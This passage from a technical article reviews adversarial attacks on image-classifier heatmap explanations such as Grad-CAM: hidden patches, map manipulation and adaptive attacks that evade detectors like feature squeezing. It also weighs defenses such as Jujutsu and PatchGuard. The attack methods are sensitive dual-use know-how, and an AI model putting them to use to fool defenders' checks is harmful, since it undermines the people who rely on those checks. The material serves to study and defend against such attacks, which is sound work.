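The hidden patches got no more heat than they would have if the heat were spread evenly across the image, and usually less. Hiding them weakened the attack somewhat on VGG-19, where the model gave the attacker's chosen label in only 78 percent of cases, but the patch still changed the original label in 97 percent. Hiding the patch did not weaken the attack on GAIN, even though that network's training was meant to make its maps more accurate.

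An unusually dark corner of the map could reveal the patch, so in a further experiment on VGG-19, the researchers made the map more uniform. The patch then accounted for 15 percent of the heat and made the model output the chosen label 83.5 percent of the time.

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction. They reason that the patch must have caused the error because nothing else in the image had changed. That is true of the pixels, but Grad-CAM scores features deep in the network, and a patch can alter features some distance away, as happened in Lovisotto and colleagues' attacks on object detectors. A map could correctly show where the decisive features are and still lead the engineer away from the patch that produced them.

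This matters for SentiNet and Jujutsu because they move only the region that the map selects. Subramanya and colleagues also made hidden patches that work on many images, which the second check should catch. On GAIN, they tested one such patch for each of 20 target classes, and none held more than 3.7 percent of the heat. For 19 of the classes, the patch made the model predict the target class at least 84 percent of the time. A defender who used Grad-CAM to choose what to paste would probably have tested a harmless part of the picture.

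### Changing the map and the answer separately

Hidden patches are one example of a more general weakness. The prediction and the map are different functions of the same image and weights, so an attacker can often change one while barely changing the other, or steer each toward a different goal.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) reports that two similar images with the same predicted label can have very different maps. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it finds that the direction in pixel space that changes the map fastest is roughly at right angles to the one that changes the prediction score fastest. This is not very surprising, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions are usually within two degrees of a right angle. But a near-right angle is enough for an attacker, because a small step that changes the map a lot then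 has little effect on the prediction.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that hard-to-see changes to an image made one map display the words "this explanation was manipulated", while the model's output stayed nearly constant. Subramanya and colleagues point out that a changed map isn't always wrong, because the altered image may contain stronger evidence for the same label in a new place, but this seems unlikely when the map spells out a sentence.

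Other researchers changed the model instead of the image, as Pruthi and colleagues did with attention in text models. One experiment in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) started with a network trained to resist attacks and altered its weights to mislead Grad-CAM. The network's accuracy held steady on both clean and attacked images. Two networks can therefore have different Grad-CAM maps even if they are about equally robust on average.

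*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why this is possible. Real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Training fixes what a model does on that surface, but its slope in directions that leave the surface can be chosen freely. Suppose two pixels are equally bright in every real image, and consider the model

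$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$$

The term in brackets is zero for every real image, so all values of *c* give the same answers. The gradient is (1 + *c*, −*c*). With *c* = 0 the map highlights only the first pixel, with *c* = −1 only the second, and with *c* = 9 it shows large effects of opposite sign, 10 and −9.

In this example, the gradient map still measures vulnerability accurately. An attacker who can raise only the first pixel by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 when *c* is 0, by nothing when *c* is −1, and by 1 when *c* is 9, as the gradients indicate. Keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface, which is (0.5, 0.5) in every case, would make the map independent of *c*. That map would better describe the model's behavior on real images, but it would hide the difference in vulnerability that matters to the engineer. Adding the same function to all logits, by contrast,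 changes the map but leaves every attack as effective as before.

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) changed the label and controlled the map at the same time. They tested four kinds of map on two ImageNet classifiers and gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the map. The attacks produced the chosen wrong label on 96 to 100 percent of images, almost as often as attacks that ignored the map.

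They measured how much the areas highlighted after an attack overlapped with those in the clean image's map, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas. For a method that searches for a small region whose removal lowers the prediction, the average overlap was 0.21 after an ordinary attack and 0.65 after the combined one. For maps produced by a separately trained network, it rose from 0.29 to 0.93. An alarm based on a shift in the map might catch the ordinary attacks, but it would miss many of the combined ones even if the defender had the clean image for comparison. For plain gradient maps, the overlap was only slightly higher after the combined attack than after the ordinary one.

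Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, extended this work to vision transformers with an attack called A-SAGE, which can change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels. When they altered 1,000 photographs to fool one transformer, CaiT-S, the photographs also fooled seven other transformers 79 to 92 percent of the time and ResNet-50 about half the time. Photographs altered to fool the transformer ViT-B fooled the other transformers only 38 to 51 percent of the time.

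After the attack, the similarity between the old and new relevance maps was close to zero. Zheng and colleagues argue that the new maps make the wrong answer look justified. In one example, a model calls an espresso "eggnog" and its attention moves to the white froth. Low similarity doesn't show that the new maps are convincing, since a map can change completely without becoming so, and the evidence that they are is mainly selected pictures. The attack alters the map for the true label, whereas a user would normally look at the map for the label the model gave.

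The parts of A-SAGE that disturb attention and the map also helped it cause more errors. In a comparison with another source model, they raised the average success rate on other transformers from 76 to 83 percent. Moving relevance away from the espresso probably also weakens the correct answer, so here the attacker's two goals support each other.

### Maps that are wrong without an attack

A map can mislead because someone optimized against it or because it was inaccurate to begin with. Subramanya and colleagues' experiments with hidden patches show both failures. On VGG-19, Grad-CAM located ordinary patches well and failed only when the researchers optimized against it. On GAIN, it missed two patches that they had not tried to hide. Most of the ordinary patches for GAIN contained between 48 and 98 percent of the map's heat, but the "bus" patch contained 0.0 percent and the "plant" patch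 1.1 percent, although they caused the intended misclassification 93 and 99 percent of the time.

Deletion tests and planted flaws can reveal a map that is wrong on inputs that no one has tampered with. A good result doesn't show that the map will withstand an adaptive attacker, because these tests don't include inputs designed to fool it. A map that is hard to manipulate can also be useless, since an attacker can't change a map that is always blank.

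The accounts clerk, who handles scans from trusted suppliers, mainly has to worry about maps that are wrong on ordinary pages, while the engineer also has to worry about manipulation. A better attribution method may solve the clerk's problem, but an attacker who can compute the new map can optimize against it too.

### Smoothing the map or the image

One reply to manipulation is to limit how fast a map can change. If *K* is an upper limit on how sharply the model's output curves, the gradient satisfies

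$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|\le K\|\delta\|$$

A change of length 0.1 can shift a gradient of length 2 by at most 1 (50 percent) when *K* = 10, and by at most 0.1 (5 percent) when *K* = 1. Dombrowski and colleagues derive a limit on manipulation from the geometry of the network and use it to propose more robust maps. One way to lower the curvature is to round off the sharp corner of each ReLU when computing the map.

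A limit of this kind holds against every attack that stays within the allowed change, including attacks nobody has thought of. But it is useful only for small changes. An attacker with a sticker can completely alter the pixels under it, so $\|\delta\|$ is large and the limit allows almost any map.

Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman tested Jujutsu's smoothed map against an adaptive patch attack. They optimized patches covering 7 percent of the image both to cause the chosen error and to stay out of the box that Jujutsu marks as suspicious. The success rate fell from 99 percent on undefended models to an average of 4.9 percent on defended ones. *SentiNet* also reports robustness against adaptive attackers who target its components.

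Jujutsu's result is encouraging, but it seems to conflict with the hidden patches that beat Grad-CAM. This may be because the maps differ, and because a patch that must work on many images at random positions is harder to make than one tailored to a single photograph. Limited computation may also have weakened the attack on Jujutsu. The attack was so slow to compute that the researchers used a rougher version of the map and a tenth as many training images as for their ordinary patches, and one patch still took around 18 days.

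Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's goals, since a patch needs a large influence to change the label and a small one to avoid showing up on the map. An attacker could get around this conflict, because a gradient can be zero where the output has leveled off, as in the flat ReLU example. A patch that pushed the model far into such a flat region could control the label and still look dim on the map, so a stronger attack might succeed more than 4.9 percent of the time.

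Jujutsu's repair step was easier to defeat when it erased only part of the suspicious region. When it erased a random half of the region, patches designed for that setting succeeded 28 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Erasing the whole region lowered their average success rate from 48 to 22 percent.

A defender can smooth the image instead of the map. Feature squeezing compares the model's prediction on an image with its prediction on a simplified copy, and flags the image if they differ. Zhang and colleagues tested it against their combined attack, then adapted the attack so that the simplified copy would get the same wrong label. In the last two columns, the first number is for attacks on the map that searches for a small decisive region, and the second is for attacks on the map from a separately trained network.

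| How the copy was simplified | Ordinary attacks detected | Combined attacks detected | Adapted attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color depth reduced to 2 bits | 92.3% | 84.1% / 94.0% | 11.7% / 29.4% |
| Color depth reduced to 3 bits | 72.7% | 89.2% / 88.3% | 35.9% / 13.9% |
| Local smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% / 99.0% | 16.5% / 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% / 75.3% | 51.7% / 29.4% |

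Local smoothing was the best detector against ordinary attacks, but when the attacker accounted for it, it caught almost none of the attacks in one case and a sixth of them in the other. The maps from these adapted attacks still overlapped with the maps from unattacked inputs by 0.61 and 0.94. Someone who tested only ordinary attacks would have recommended a defense that an informed attacker could easily get around.

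### Several maps, or an intervention

Zhang and colleagues found that an image designed to fool one kind of map often failed to fool another, and they suggest using several kinds together. This would help against an attacker who doesn't know which maps the defender uses. The finding is weaker evidence that it would help against one who knows and optimizes against all of them at once. They also propose training the maps on attacked images, which reduced the gap between what the classifier does and what the map shows.

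A patch hidden from one map can also be partly hidden from another. On GAIN, an occlusion map put 80.4 percent of its heat on an ordinary patch, but 31.6 percent on a patch that Subramanya and colleagues had hidden only from Grad-CAM. That is still almost four times what the patch would get if heat were spread evenly over the image, while Grad-CAM gave it less than half of that even share. Occlusion probably held up better because it tests the model's response directly. They did not optimize a patch against occlusion itself, so an attacker might get below 31.6 percent.

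An engineer can also skip the heatmap and cover each part of the invoice in turn. To evade this check, an attacker has to change how the model responds to covered images, not just how a heatmap looks. One way is to place two patches, each enough to cause the error on its own, like the total that is printed twice. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman suggest finding and repairing such patches one after another until no suspicious region remains, and report good results with two and three patches.

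Some masking defenses come with a proof, so there is no need to guess what an adaptive attacker might try. PatchCleanser builds on the observation that small masks change a model's prediction less often on clean images than on attacked ones. PatchGuard limits how much of the image can affect each feature and masks the features with the most evidence for a class, wherever they are. In the ImageNet comparison by Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, PatchGuard guaranteed the right answer on only 11.7 percent of images and had a false-positive rate of 44.7 percent. Jujutsu gave the right answer on 77.5 percent of patched images. The accuracy figures measure different things, because PatchGuard's holds for any patch within the size limit, while Jujutsu's holds only for the patches tested.
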